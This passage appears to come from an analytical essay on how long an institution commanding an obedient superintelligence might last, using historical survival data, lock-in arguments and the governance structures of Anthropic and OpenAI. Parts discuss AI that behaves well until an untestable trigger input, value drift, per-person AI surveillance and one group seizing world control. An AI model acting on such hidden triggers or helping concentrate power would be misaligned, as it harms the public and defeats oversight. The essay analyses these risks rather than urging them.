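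The effect can appear even when an institution is growing weaker. If its risk of ending rises in proportion to some power of its age, and the starting level of that risk is uncertain, survival can still raise the estimate of its remaining life. The effect disappears if the risk rises exponentially, as the risk of death does for people through most of adult life.

The table compares three estimates of the chance of lasting another 300 years. The middle column uses Ord's formula with a maximum risk of 2% per year.

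| Present age | Gott's rule | Unknown constant risk, 0 to 2% | Known constant risk, mean of 298 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly founded | no estimate | 17% | 37% |
| 50 years | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 200 years | 40% | 41% | 37% |
| 1,000 years | 77% | 77% | 37% |

Ord's formula and Gott's rule nearly agree for old institutions, and the choice of maximum risk matters mainly for new ones. Raising the maximum from 2% to 4% lowers a newly founded institution's chance of lasting 300 years from 17% to 8%, while a 1,000-year-old institution's chance of lasting another 300 years stays at 77%.

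Ord notes that the effect eventually fades if every institution's risk is above some minimum, rather than possibly very close to zero. If annual risks are spread evenly between 0.2% and 2%, a new institution has a 0.8% chance of lasting 1,000 years, compared with 5% if the risk could be as low as zero. Wars, coups and bad successions could easily impose such a minimum on any body that holds supreme power.

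Ord also distinguishes calibration from accuracy. If someone predicts, every year of every person's life, that the person will live for as many more years as they have already lived, half the predictions will be too high and half too low. The method is perfectly calibrated in this sense, but it predicts that a 60-year-old will reach 120. A planner with a survival curve can make more accurate predictions by using it.

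The lifespan records offer only limited support for the Lindy effect. The risk that a constitution will end falls somewhat with age, but the risk for empires is roughly constant, and Scheffer and colleagues found that it rose with age in premodern states. The evidence on companies, whose boards are another candidate for command, is also unfavourable. *The mortality of companies* reports that the lifespans of Italian, Spanish and French firms are close to exponential, which means that their risk stays roughly constant with age. Some theories predict that risk rises as firms accumulate rules or adapt too closely to conditions that later change.

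The forecast also depends on what counts as the same thing, a problem raised in *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a forum post about using the effect for prediction. For Iran, the simple version of the Lindy effect predicts another 101 years of autocracy, another 47 years of the Islamic Republic and another nine months of the present supreme leader. These forecasts are compatible, but a planner would have to decide which one matters before being reassured by it.

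### Institutions that have only just begun

A new commanding institution would have no past duration to count in its favour. Gott says he would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see its beginning, which is a special time. The founding of a council is also a special time, so the rule would not apply then either.

Under this rule, a one-year-old institution has only 1 chance in 301 of lasting another 300 years. To have a 90% chance, it would need to be 2,700 years old, older than any institution in the table of long-lived bodies.

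Under the Lindy effect, the newest institutions have the shortest expected remaining lives. If survival is evidence of sturdiness, a new institution does not have that evidence yet. A risk of failure that falls with age is also highest at the start, when a council would still be settling disputes about its own rules.

Some new states go through a dangerous early period. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long African political systems last, found that in some countries the risk of a system ending follows a U-shape. The risk is high when the system is new, levels off as the government wins over or excludes its opponents, and climbs again as the system loses legitimacy. More than 70% of the countries with this pattern scored as seriously or extremely fragile on an index of state weakness. Other countries showed different patterns.

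Giving command of a superintelligence to an institution that is already old would not avoid the problem, because it would be as new to that role as any other institution. Gott's rule gives a body that has existed for 2,000 years, about as long as the papacy by its own reckoning, an 87% chance of lasting another 300. The papacy's age is evidence that it can survive as a religious authority, but by 1870 it had lost almost all of its own territory.

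## Where the comparison with past institutions fails

These odds all assume that an institution commanding a superintelligence would face the same yearly risk of ending as past institutions did. A superintelligence would change that risk by giving the institution an army that could not desert, which no earlier ruler had. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could bring the risk close to zero.

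They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that people could use AGI to build an institution that pursues a chosen set of goals for millions of years, though they do not predict that anyone will. If they are right, the historical odds of survival are much too low for some institutions. Whether they are too low for the plan depends largely on whether its AI pursues fixed goals or takes orders.

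### The argument for near-permanent institutions

The first premise concerns storage. A computer can protect a record of the founders' goals by keeping several copies and going with the majority wherever they differ. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of an error at any point. A majority of three copies is then wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits one building destroys every copy inside it, so the institution has to spread its copies around the world.

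The stored goals could also be far more detailed than a written charter. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology creates. But an institution could consult an AI that had studied its founders' wishes at length, or a digital copy of a founder's brain if such copies become possible.

But better storage would have saved few past institutions. The text of Brazil's 1934 constitution was still available to anyone when Getúlio Vargas declared it void. An exact record helps settle what the founders meant, but someone still has to carry out their wishes.

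The second premise is that AI systems could do this faithfully. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of it than of the other two. They point out, however, that their institution needs only a fairly easy version of alignment. Human-level AI is enough, and it can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution can ban faster rivals. Small errors in the AI's goals may not matter either. For example, an AI that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction does not have to judge every borderline case as its makers would.

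An AI that starts out faithful could still drift, because it has to keep learning to stay competent. New experiences can change people's values, because those values are connected to their other habits of thought, and the same may be true of AI. To guard against this, the institution could keep an untouched copy of the original system. Before an important decision, it would start several fresh copies, give each one the evidence in a different order and compare their judgements. Copies that had learned little would supervise those that had learned a lot, and frequent resets would limit how far any copy could drift. If an argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could shield them from it. An extremely cautious institution could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

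Testing would not catch every fault, because an AI could behave well until it received an input that its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number. To rule this out, the institution would have to inspect the AI's internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but acknowledge that they cannot exclude every source of drift.

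The third premise is that the institution could prevent disruption from outside. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, civilisation has a 99.97% chance of surviving 300 years but only a 37% chance of surviving a million years. The claim that an institution could last millions of years therefore requires AI to survive disasters that people would not. Finnveden and colleagues expect that it could, because machines do not catch diseases and can run on nuclear power when dust blocks the sun.

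A premise of the argument is that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance over its human opponents. In the extreme case, it could assign one AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that $10 an hour in 2022 was enough to rent roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times the world's economic output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be $7 trillion a year. They cite past trends in which computing became between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take between 8 and 26 years.

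They think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped others from building powerful weapons or leaving to found a rival in space. Their main doubt is about hacking, which could do more damage in a world with centralised power.

### Causes that a superintelligence could remove

Finnveden and colleagues list four sources of instability in past governments and argue that each may matter less in future. The first, foreign intervention, was far more dangerous for some institutions than for others. Outside forces closed 79 of the 125 German-speaking abbeys that ended, while foreign wars ended only 7 of 282 Chinese emperors' reigns.

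An institution that governed the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and its members could not compare it with other countries. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

However, the danger from other countries could be greatest just before an institution reaches that position. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that countries outside the first AGI project might steal its AI model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or launch military strikes to stop it from becoming a world government. The historical risk of conquest would disappear only if the institution survived this period.

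The second source is ageing and death. Djuve and colleagues found that leaders' natural deaths rarely end a regime directly. But these deaths lead to successions, which are dangerous. Medicine might stop rulers from ageing, but this could prolong their rule only slightly. According to an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and colleagues mention, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

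The Chinese records suggest a larger gain, but still not enough for reigns to last centuries. Rivals, rebels and foreign enemies removed emperors at a rate of about 3.4% per year. If that rate had stayed the same, an emperor who never aged would have reigned for about 30 years on average instead of 12. His chance of reigning for 300 years would have been about 1 in 25,000.

The true effect could be larger or smaller, because ageing also affects the other risks. Without ageing, officials would not have to prepare for an old ruler's death, which would remove one motive for a coup. But an heir who could never inherit by waiting would have more reason to plot. Ageing may affect an institution's purpose more than its survival. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

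The third source, technological and social change, does not appear as a separate cause in the lifespan data because it usually works through the others. For example, the printing press helped Protestantism spread, and the Reformation then closed many abbeys. Finnveden and colleagues give two reasons why such change could stop bringing institutions down. Society might reach technological maturity, the point at which all major technologies exist. Even before then, a new invention would be unlikely to help a powerless group defeat an institution with an overwhelming lead. But an institution commanding a superintelligence would first have to survive the years in which most of those technologies arrived.

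Internal rebellion is the fourth source. Djuve and colleagues find that regimes end most often through coups and through changes directed by the rulers themselves. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a dataset in which coups account for more than half of the roughly 145 irregular exits of leaders between 1945 and 2015. Another dataset lists 245 removals of leaders by coup between 1950 and 2024. Both datasets count exits of leaders, so they include coups that left the regime in place.

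A rebellion can succeed because soldiers and officials join it or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. Loyal machines in the army and civil service would prevent such defections, and a government with a large enough advantage in power could defeat any rebels. But if the machines obey a council, its members can still carry out a coup. On a council of nine that decides by majority vote, five members could expel the other four and take control without needing to persuade any soldiers.

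Finnveden and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive. It leaves out change directed by the rulers themselves, which an obedient superintelligence would not prevent.

### Fixed goals and living commanders

The lock-in argument is strongest for an AI that pursues fixed goals. William MacAskill describes such a system in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his scenario, a dominant power trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and designs all military and police machines to obey it. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places and reloads the original to check whether later versions have drifted. MacAskill compares this to having the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton interpret the US Constitution, rather than leaving it to the Supreme Court.

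The plan replaces the stored constitution with living people. Finnveden and colleagues describe such an institution as "stable in the face of everything but those people's decisions". For a commanding council, that exception covers quarrels, disputed successions and changes of mind, which together caused much of the instability in past institutions.

Suppose the Great Council of Venice had received a machine in 1297, when it restricted its membership to certain families. A machine with the fixed goal of enforcing the rules of 1297 would have refused to admit new families in 1381, sell seats in 1646 or dissolve the council in 1797. A machine that obeyed the council would have helped with the first two changes. In 1797, the council voted without a quorum to dissolve itself, and the machine would have had to decide whether that vote counted as an order.

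The fixed machine would have preserved the council much better. But it would still be governing Venice for the same families today, regardless of what they or other Venetians wanted.

The table compares the effects of the two designs on the main causes of failure. It assumes that the institution has already become dominant.

| Cause | AI with fixed goals | AI that obeys a living council |
|---|---|---|
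| Foreign attack | mostly removed | mostly removed |
| Revolt by soldiers or officials | mostly removed | mostly removed |
| Death of leaders | removed | kept, unless members stop ageing |
| Quarrels among the rulers | mostly removed | kept |
| Rulers change the rules or purpose | removed | kept, and easier to carry out |
| Mistakes in the founders' goals | kept, and harder to correct | correctable while the council is willing |
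| Technical failure of the AI | added | added |

A government could combine the two designs. Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting an institution change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An AI could then carry out ordinary orders but refuse to cancel an election. This would remove some of the risks in the right-hand column, but the AI would no longer be fully obedient.

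The first AGI project may nevertheless choose to make its AI fully obedient. *AGI and World Government* says the most obvious approach is to give the project's governing board ultimate authority over the AI, including the power to change its constitution. The paper favors having the board govern under a temporary arrangement that the member countries must renegotiate after a set number of years, which would not be a plan for one body to command the AI for centuries.

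In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill also argued against fixing detailed goals forever. He said that nobody knows enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that locking in today's best guesses risks making hidden errors permanent. The designer of a commanding institution therefore has to choose between fixed goals, which could last longer but might be wrong, and living commanders, who could correct a mistake but could also abandon a good purpose.

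### Dangers with no precedent

AI could also add risks that no past institution faced, such as a much faster pace of events. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI would speed up the technological and social changes behind wars and shifts of power. If this made an institution's yearly risk ten times as high, 300 years would carry as much danger as 3,000 years did before. Arbesman's figures give an ancient empire a 26% chance of lasting 300 years. At ten times the yearly risk, that chance would fall to about 1 in 800,000, and cutting the higher risk by 90% would only bring it back to 26%.

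Fast change could also make previously safe rules unsafe. *AGI and World Government* warns that if a council gave each member country votes in proportion to its population, a country could seize power by creating people quickly, either as digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. The paper therefore favours fixed votes, but acknowledges that these could become very unrepresentative as populations changed.

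A single worldwide command would remove another safeguard, the presence of other governments. When a past empire made a terrible decision, people elsewhere could avoid the same mistake, and a neighbour might replace the failing government. Under a single command, nobody could look to a second institution to see whether a different policy worked better. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson describes global governance as a single point of failure that increases the risk of both collective suicide and permanent totalitarian rule.

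Even if the council stayed united, its control could fail for technical reasons. If it replaced its AI with a more capable model every two years, it would do so 150 times in 300 years. To have a 90% chance that every new model was obedient, the council would need each replacement's chance of failure to be below about 1 in 1,400. The council could stop upgrading, but it would then have to prevent everyone else from building better AI.

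In a discussion of Leong's forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that each generation of aligned AI could help people align the next, and could warn them if the method was reaching its limits. This help would probably lower the risk at each replacement, but a fault that one generation missed could pass to the next.

### Hanson's objections

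Hanson doubts that immortality would make anyone's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Individual people also change their values during their lives. Immortality alone would not let anyone take over the world either, because many immortal beings could compete with one another.

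Hanson makes a similar point about software, which can be copied perfectly but still "rots". As programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, its parts become more dependent on one another. Each change then takes more work than the last, until it is easier to write a new program. He sees the same pattern in legal systems and gives the example of the emperor Justinian, who had Roman law reorganised and simplified.

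MacAskill's proposal to reload the original AI is a partial answer. A stored copy does not decay, and nobody has to keep adding to it. But the world changes, so the reloaded AI must learn a great deal before it can judge a new case, and Finnveden and colleagues worry that this learning could cause drift. The method is also much less useful to a living council. Its members could consult a record of the founders, but under the plan the AI obeys the members, who may ignore the record.

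Hanson's view of world government only partly supports the plan's critics. He worries that such a government might decay, partly because it would lack outside competition. But in another post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that this lack of competition could also make it easier for a world government to preserve itself, even if it was harmful. Both could be true, because a decaying world government would have no neighbours that could finish it off, as decaying empires usually had.

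In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that a world government like today's governments probably would not last long, but that a more competent one with bad goals might be very effective at preventing rivals. He has in mind a government that uses betting markets to choose policies, but a superintelligence could supply the same competence. If he is right, the plan would be more likely to keep one institution in power than the historical odds suggest, though it might not be more likely to keep that institution useful.

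### Competition and immortal groups

Hanson had earlier criticized the lock-in idea on the grounds that competition would keep the world changing. Holden Karnofsky, who had written a series of essays about the effects of advanced AI, responded in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). He agreed that competition between societies would be harder for technology to remove than ageing, natural disasters or weak government control, since governments with advanced AI could still attack one another.

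Karnofsky gave three ways in which that competition might end. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months and take control of the world. Major powers might agree to divide up space and leave one another alone. Settlements in space might also be much easier to defend than to attack. He said he was far from confident in this reasoning, and he also considered a future in which competition continued but predictably led to the most ambitious and aggressive beings dominating.

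Barnett is more sceptical that one group would gain such a lead. In the 2024 forum discussion, he argued that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology. A gun gives its owner little power over people who also have guns, and a superintelligence might give its owner little power over rivals with their own. If so, a commanding institution would still face most of the foreign risk that past states did.

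When another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, replied that groups in power could now become immortal, Barnett objected to the idea that they would never change, die or rot. He thought some kinds of lock-in were likely but the more radical versions unlikely. One of his reasons was that civilisation has never had much central control over its cultural values, so they might change a great deal even in a world with aligned AI. This is a reasonable starting point, but no past government could design its citizens' values or preserve a ruler's mind, so the comparison may fail for the same reason that lifespan data may.

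### MacAskill's case for lasting effects

MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux but compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. He argues that people could gain several new ways to fix the future in place. Rulers could live indefinitely, and parents or governments could choose the values of the next generation. People might even alter their own minds so they could never change a particular belief. In one of his examples, Stalin fills the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself.

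MacAskill also argues that rulers would not need all of this technology at the start. A world government that can secure its power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Five such periods, each twice as long as the one before, would cover 310 years. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each period, it would have a 59% chance of surviving all five, and that chance would keep falling with every further period. For the government to last indefinitely, its chance of failure also has to fall from one period to the next. If that chance started at 10% and halved each time, the government would have an 82% chance of lasting 310 years and an 81% chance of lasting forever.

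The first period may be the hardest to survive. If a new regime fails at the average rate for autocratic regimes since 1946, it has a 61% chance of lasting 10 years. An obedient superintelligence might greatly raise that chance, but the later periods give no grounds for confidence about the first.

MacAskill's earlier book compared society to molten glass, which is easy to shape while hot and then sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) called the claim that history follows this pattern contentious. The lifespan records do not settle the dispute, because constitutions seem to become somewhat less likely to end as they age, while premodern states became more likely to.

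Even if MacAskill is right, his conclusion gives the plan only limited support. He cares more about whether values last than about whether a particular regime does. For example, he thinks it would matter for the long-term future whether the United States or China became dominant after superintelligence was created, even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically. An institution commanding a superintelligence could therefore have a permanent effect on history and still lose power within a century.

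The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, which responds to the essay series that includes this paper, calls his arguments "surprisingly robust" but expresses doubt that many of the proposed measures would have the effect he wants. A reader's comment on *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper for Forethought, raises a problem similar to Hanson's. If several immortal institutions have conflicting values, they may compete indefinitely, and natural selection could then shape the result.

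How well the historical comparison holds depends largely on how quickly AI improves and how many groups share in the improvement. In that summary, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, begins within ten years at more than 1 in 3. *AGI and World Government* acknowledges that nobody knows how fast, long or concentrated such a rise would be. If it were short or widely shared, the commanding institution would still have rivals, so the historical odds would be more relevant.

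### The odds with a superintelligence

These arguments can be turned into numbers by asking how much of the historical risk a superintelligence would remove. If it removes a share r of a constant yearly risk, the chance of lasting t years becomes

S(t) = exp(-(1 - r)t/m)

where m is the mean lifespan of the past institutions. With Arbesman's mean of 220 years, removing 80% of the risk raises the chance of lasting 300 years from 26% to 76%. To raise it to 90%, the superintelligence would have to remove about 92%.

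| Past institutions | 300-year chance with half the risk removed | With 80% removed | Share to remove for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benedictine abbeys | 76% | 90% | 81% |
| Ciliberti's empires | 60% | 82% | 90% |
| Arbesman's empires | 51% | 76% | 92% |
| Kemp's largest empires | 38% | 68% | 95% |
| Major Chinese dynasties | 22% | 54% | 97% |
| National constitutions | 0.3% | 10% | 99.1% |

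The choice of past institutions still matters when the superintelligence reduces the risk, but it matters less. The empires in Arbesman's data are about 27,000 times as likely as constitutions to last 300 years if the risk is not reduced, but less than eight times as likely if the superintelligence removes 80% of it.

Nobody has measured how much risk an obedient superintelligence would remove, but the records of how rulers and abbeys ended give a rough idea. Of about 114 Chinese emperors who lost power by force, civil and foreign wars removed a third, and members of the elite removed the rest. Outside forces caused 63% of the abbey closures. A superintelligence that protected its commanders from such wars and outside forces, but not from one another, might therefore remove between a third and two-thirds of the risk. An institution with a mean lifespan of 220 years would then have a roughly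 40% to 63% chance of lasting 300 years.

A superintelligence would also have to prevent about 70% of the removals by elites to eliminate 80% of the emperors' risk of losing power by force. It might do this by mediating disputes or exposing plots early, but it would need clear instructions about whom to tell if the plotters were among its own commanders.

New risks would offset some of the gain. Arbesman's estimate of an empire's yearly risk of ending is 1 in 220, or about 0.45%, and an 80% reduction would lower it to about 0.09%. If technical failures and other dangers from AI added 0.1 percentage points per year, the chance of lasting 300 years would fall from 76% to 56%. If they added more than 0.36 points, the institution's yearly risk would be higher than an ancient empire's.

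All of these figures treat the remaining risk as known, but when it is uncertain, a small chance that the institution is exceptionally durable can again account for most of its estimated chance of lasting 1,000 years. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 90% chance that the institution will last 250 years on average, as past ones did, and a 10% chance that Finnveden and colleagues are right and its risk is close to zero. The historical average alone gives a 2% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The combined estimate is about 12%, and about 10 percentage points of that come from the possibility of near-zero risk.

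| Confidence that the risk is near zero | Chance of lasting 300 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2% |
| 1% | 31% | 3% |
| 10% | 37% | 12% |
| 30% | 51% | 31% |

How confident we should be that an institution will last a thousand years depends on its design. An AI with fixed goals could plausibly reduce its risk of failure to near zero, so 10% could be too low for a dominant institution of that kind. The figure should be much lower for a living council with an obedient AI, because for a thousand years its members would have to avoid a destructive quarrel, a failed succession and a decision to give up power.

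## What a plan for centuries of command must provide for

Anyone planning for centuries of command should expect the commanding institution to end at some point, so the plan also has to account for whoever takes control of the superintelligence next.

### The chance of a destructive successor

Suppose commanding institutions last 220 years on average, as Arbesman's empires did, and a new one takes over whenever the old one ends. In 500 years there will be about 2.3 changes of command. Suppose also that each change has a 20% chance of putting a destructive commander in charge, meaning one that uses the machine to do great harm. The chance of at least one such commander in 500 years is

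1 - exp(-0.20 × 500/220) ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. The formula assumes a constant hazard.

The 20% is an assumption, because the lifespan datasets do not record whether a new ruler was destructive. At 5% per change the result is 11%, and at 50% it is 68%.

This count also leaves out destructive leaders who rise within an institution that survives. A council that changes its leader every ten years will have 50 leaders in 500 years. If each has a 1% chance of being destructive and getting control of the machine, the chance that at least one such leader gets control is about 40%.

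In the past, destructive rulers eventually died or lost power, and the people who outlived them could try to repair the damage. But a commander with a superintelligence might be able to prevent any later change. The table shows how much this matters. It uses the same 220-year mean and 20% risk, and assumes the first commander is not destructive.

| Years from the start | Chance that a destructive commander is in charge, if later changes can remove one | The same chance, if the first destructive commander prevents all later changes |
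|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 9% |
| 300 | 15% | 24% |
| 500 | 18% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 60% |

When later changes are possible, the chance levels off at 20%. When they are not, it keeps rising towards certainty.

Whether durability is desirable therefore depends on whether the commander is good. If the machine removed 80% of the institution's yearly risk of ending, the chance of a destructive successor within 500 years would fall from 37% to 9%. But the same protection would raise a destructive institution's chance of still being in command after 500 years from 10% to 63%.

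In this model, if later changes remain possible, protecting the commander helps only when the first commander is less likely to be destructive than its successors. Founders will usually believe that about themselves. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* says that a very stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk, but that some kinds of stability may be crucial to liberal democracy's long-run survival.

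### Five ways to arrange command

A planner can choose from at least five arrangements or combine them. The causes of failure and the evidence in the table come from the historical record. The drawbacks are inferences, and so is the assumption that lessons from kings, presidents and monks apply to a council commanding a superintelligence.

| Arrangement | Recorded cause of failure it addresses | Likely cost | Closest evidence |
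|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual command, with no end date | struggles over a change of command | nothing removes a commander that turns bad | Benedictine abbeys lasted 555 years on average, but they had outside inspectors |
| Fixed terms, with renewal by an outside body | rulers who change the rules or the purpose | each renewal date is a reason to seize control | presidents broke or amended term limits in several Latin American countries, but Mexico's limit held |
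| Scheduled expiry, with no renewal | drift under a commander that stays too long | a gap in command if nobody is ready to take over | very little; Jefferson's 19-year limit on constitutions was only a proposal |
| Divided command, where two or more bodies must approve an order | coups by insiders | deadlock in an emergency | Venice, where councils shared power with the doge, got through 66 changes of doge |
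| Prepared handover, with the successor and procedure settled in advance | disputed successions | the successor has a motive to act early | European monarchs had a 75% lower risk of deposition under primogeniture than under election |

Any time limit on command requires a machine that refuses some orders. Suppose a council's command expires after 50 years, and in year 49 the council orders the machine to delete the expiry date. A fully obedient machine will delete it. The limit works only if the machine treats that order as invalid, so the plan must combine obedience with fixed rules.

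Fixed terms also give a commander repeated reasons to seize permanent control rather than risk being refused renewal. With 25-year terms, there would be 19 renewals before the end of year 500. If each carried a 2% chance of a seizure, the chance of at least one would be 32%. Longer terms would reduce the number of renewals but leave a bad commander in place for longer. The best evidence for fixed terms comes from democracies, which seldom break down, but a council might lack the courts, parties and press that help enforce democratic elections.

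Scheduled expiry leaves less to bargain over, since nobody has the authority to grant an extension. A commander who feared what came after losing power, as many personalist dictators do, would still have a reason to resist. A plan could reduce that fear by guaranteeing outgoing commanders' safety, though nobody has tested whether someone giving up a superintelligence would believe such a promise.

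The benefit of divided command depends on whether the bodies are independent. Suppose two bodies must both approve an order, and each has a 20% chance of coming under destructive control. If those risks are independent, the chance that both do is 4%. If the same people run both bodies, it is close to 20%. Even when the bodies are independent, requiring both to approve makes it more likely that a needed order is never given. If each has a 10% chance of being unable to act in an emergency, there is a 19% chance that the machine will receive no valid order.

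Prepared handover has the strongest evidence of the five, because Kokkonen and Sundell compared hundreds of monarchs under different succession rules. But it only makes a change of command more orderly. It does not remove a bad commander or stop one from taking over by the agreed procedure. A planner could reasonably combine it with a fixed term and divided command over orders that would be hard to reverse, though no institution has tried that combination with a superintelligence.

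### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Two leading AI companies have bodies meant to protect a mission as investors and managers change. Neither company set up its body to command a superintelligence for centuries. The terms governing these bodies are still a useful test, because the companies had to decide who appoints the people in charge, who can change the rules and what ends their power.

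Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with a public purpose, which in its case is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes two special holders of power:

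- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- A company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

The trust's power is indirect. The filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

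Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets one-year terms for trustees, who elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees in office in October 2026, with one seat empty. Only one of the four, Neil Buddy Shah, was among the original five. The trust's powers have no expiry date, but most of the people who first held them had left within about three years.

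It is harder to establish who can amend the trust. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees can agree changes with the board or with the other stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. Shortly before the October filing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company's certificate of incorporation contained no such override, so it was presumably in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. A reviewer should therefore not assume that the 2023 terms still apply.

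According to Lichtenberg, the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. The board then splits into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so stockholders could not replace all the directors in one election. Under the filing, even if the trust's own share passed to someone with no duty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

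These terms combine several of the five arrangements: perpetual power for the trust, expiry for the founders, a division of power between them and a partly prepared handover. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the founders' share would lapse after about 22 years on average. But the rule depends on founders retiring or dying. In his summary for Forethought, MacAskill describes death as a natural brake on entrenched power, and medicine that stopped ageing could remove it here too.

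If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, another rule breaks the deadlock by splitting their votes in the same proportions as those of the public stockholders. A divided council in command of a superintelligence would need a similar rule, but it might have no comparable group of outsiders to defer to.

None of these rules measures whether the company is still serving its purpose. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when providing that benefit becomes costly.

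### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives more formal power to a single body, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. OpenAI does not name any outside body that elects the Foundation's own directors.

Other stockholders also have a limited power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an assessment by critics of the company, explains that a two-thirds vote of stockholders can do this, but that stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the company in October 2025, so the others would need about 90% of their own shares to reach two-thirds without it. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

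Any change to the Foundation's powers requires the Foundation's prior approval. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general of California and Delaware 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow those powers.

The Foundation's control has no stated end date. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a special class of share would keep the Foundation in control of the board even if it sold its entire 26% stake.

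The two boards are less separate than they look. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If those nine put the company's interests first, the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors would be a weak check on the company.

The Foundation has survived, but it has also lost the right to govern AGI, which bears directly on the plan. OpenAI's structure from 2019 to 2025 reserved that right for the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain finds that the nonprofit's only remaining powers over AGI are to approve safety and security decisions and to choose or remove directors.

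### What happened when guardians used their power

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School found only three for-profit companies that had given guardians of a mission the power to override investors (described in Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). At two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the guardians lost after using that power. The trust at the third, Anthropic, has not yet faced a serious test.

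When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could protect the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever overrode the board in 2022 and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned, and the directors most focused on safety lost their seats.

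Three companies are too few for a base rate, and a superintelligence would change the comparison. OpenAI's board gave way because the company could not run without its staff. If a machine did their work, the staff's threat to leave would have little force, and the board could use much more of the power it has on paper. That would strengthen a good board but remove one of the few ways to stop a bad one.

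Fried thinks Anthropic's arrangement is more workable because, under the terms known before the October filing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Trustees who know this are unlikely to overreach. It would be hard to find outsiders who could still dismiss a commanding institution after it had gained control of a superintelligence.

### Questions for a reviewer

Fried advises anyone designing such a body to "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as the people in office. The questions below apply that advice to a plan for centuries of command.

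| Question | Answer that should count as a warning |
|---|---|
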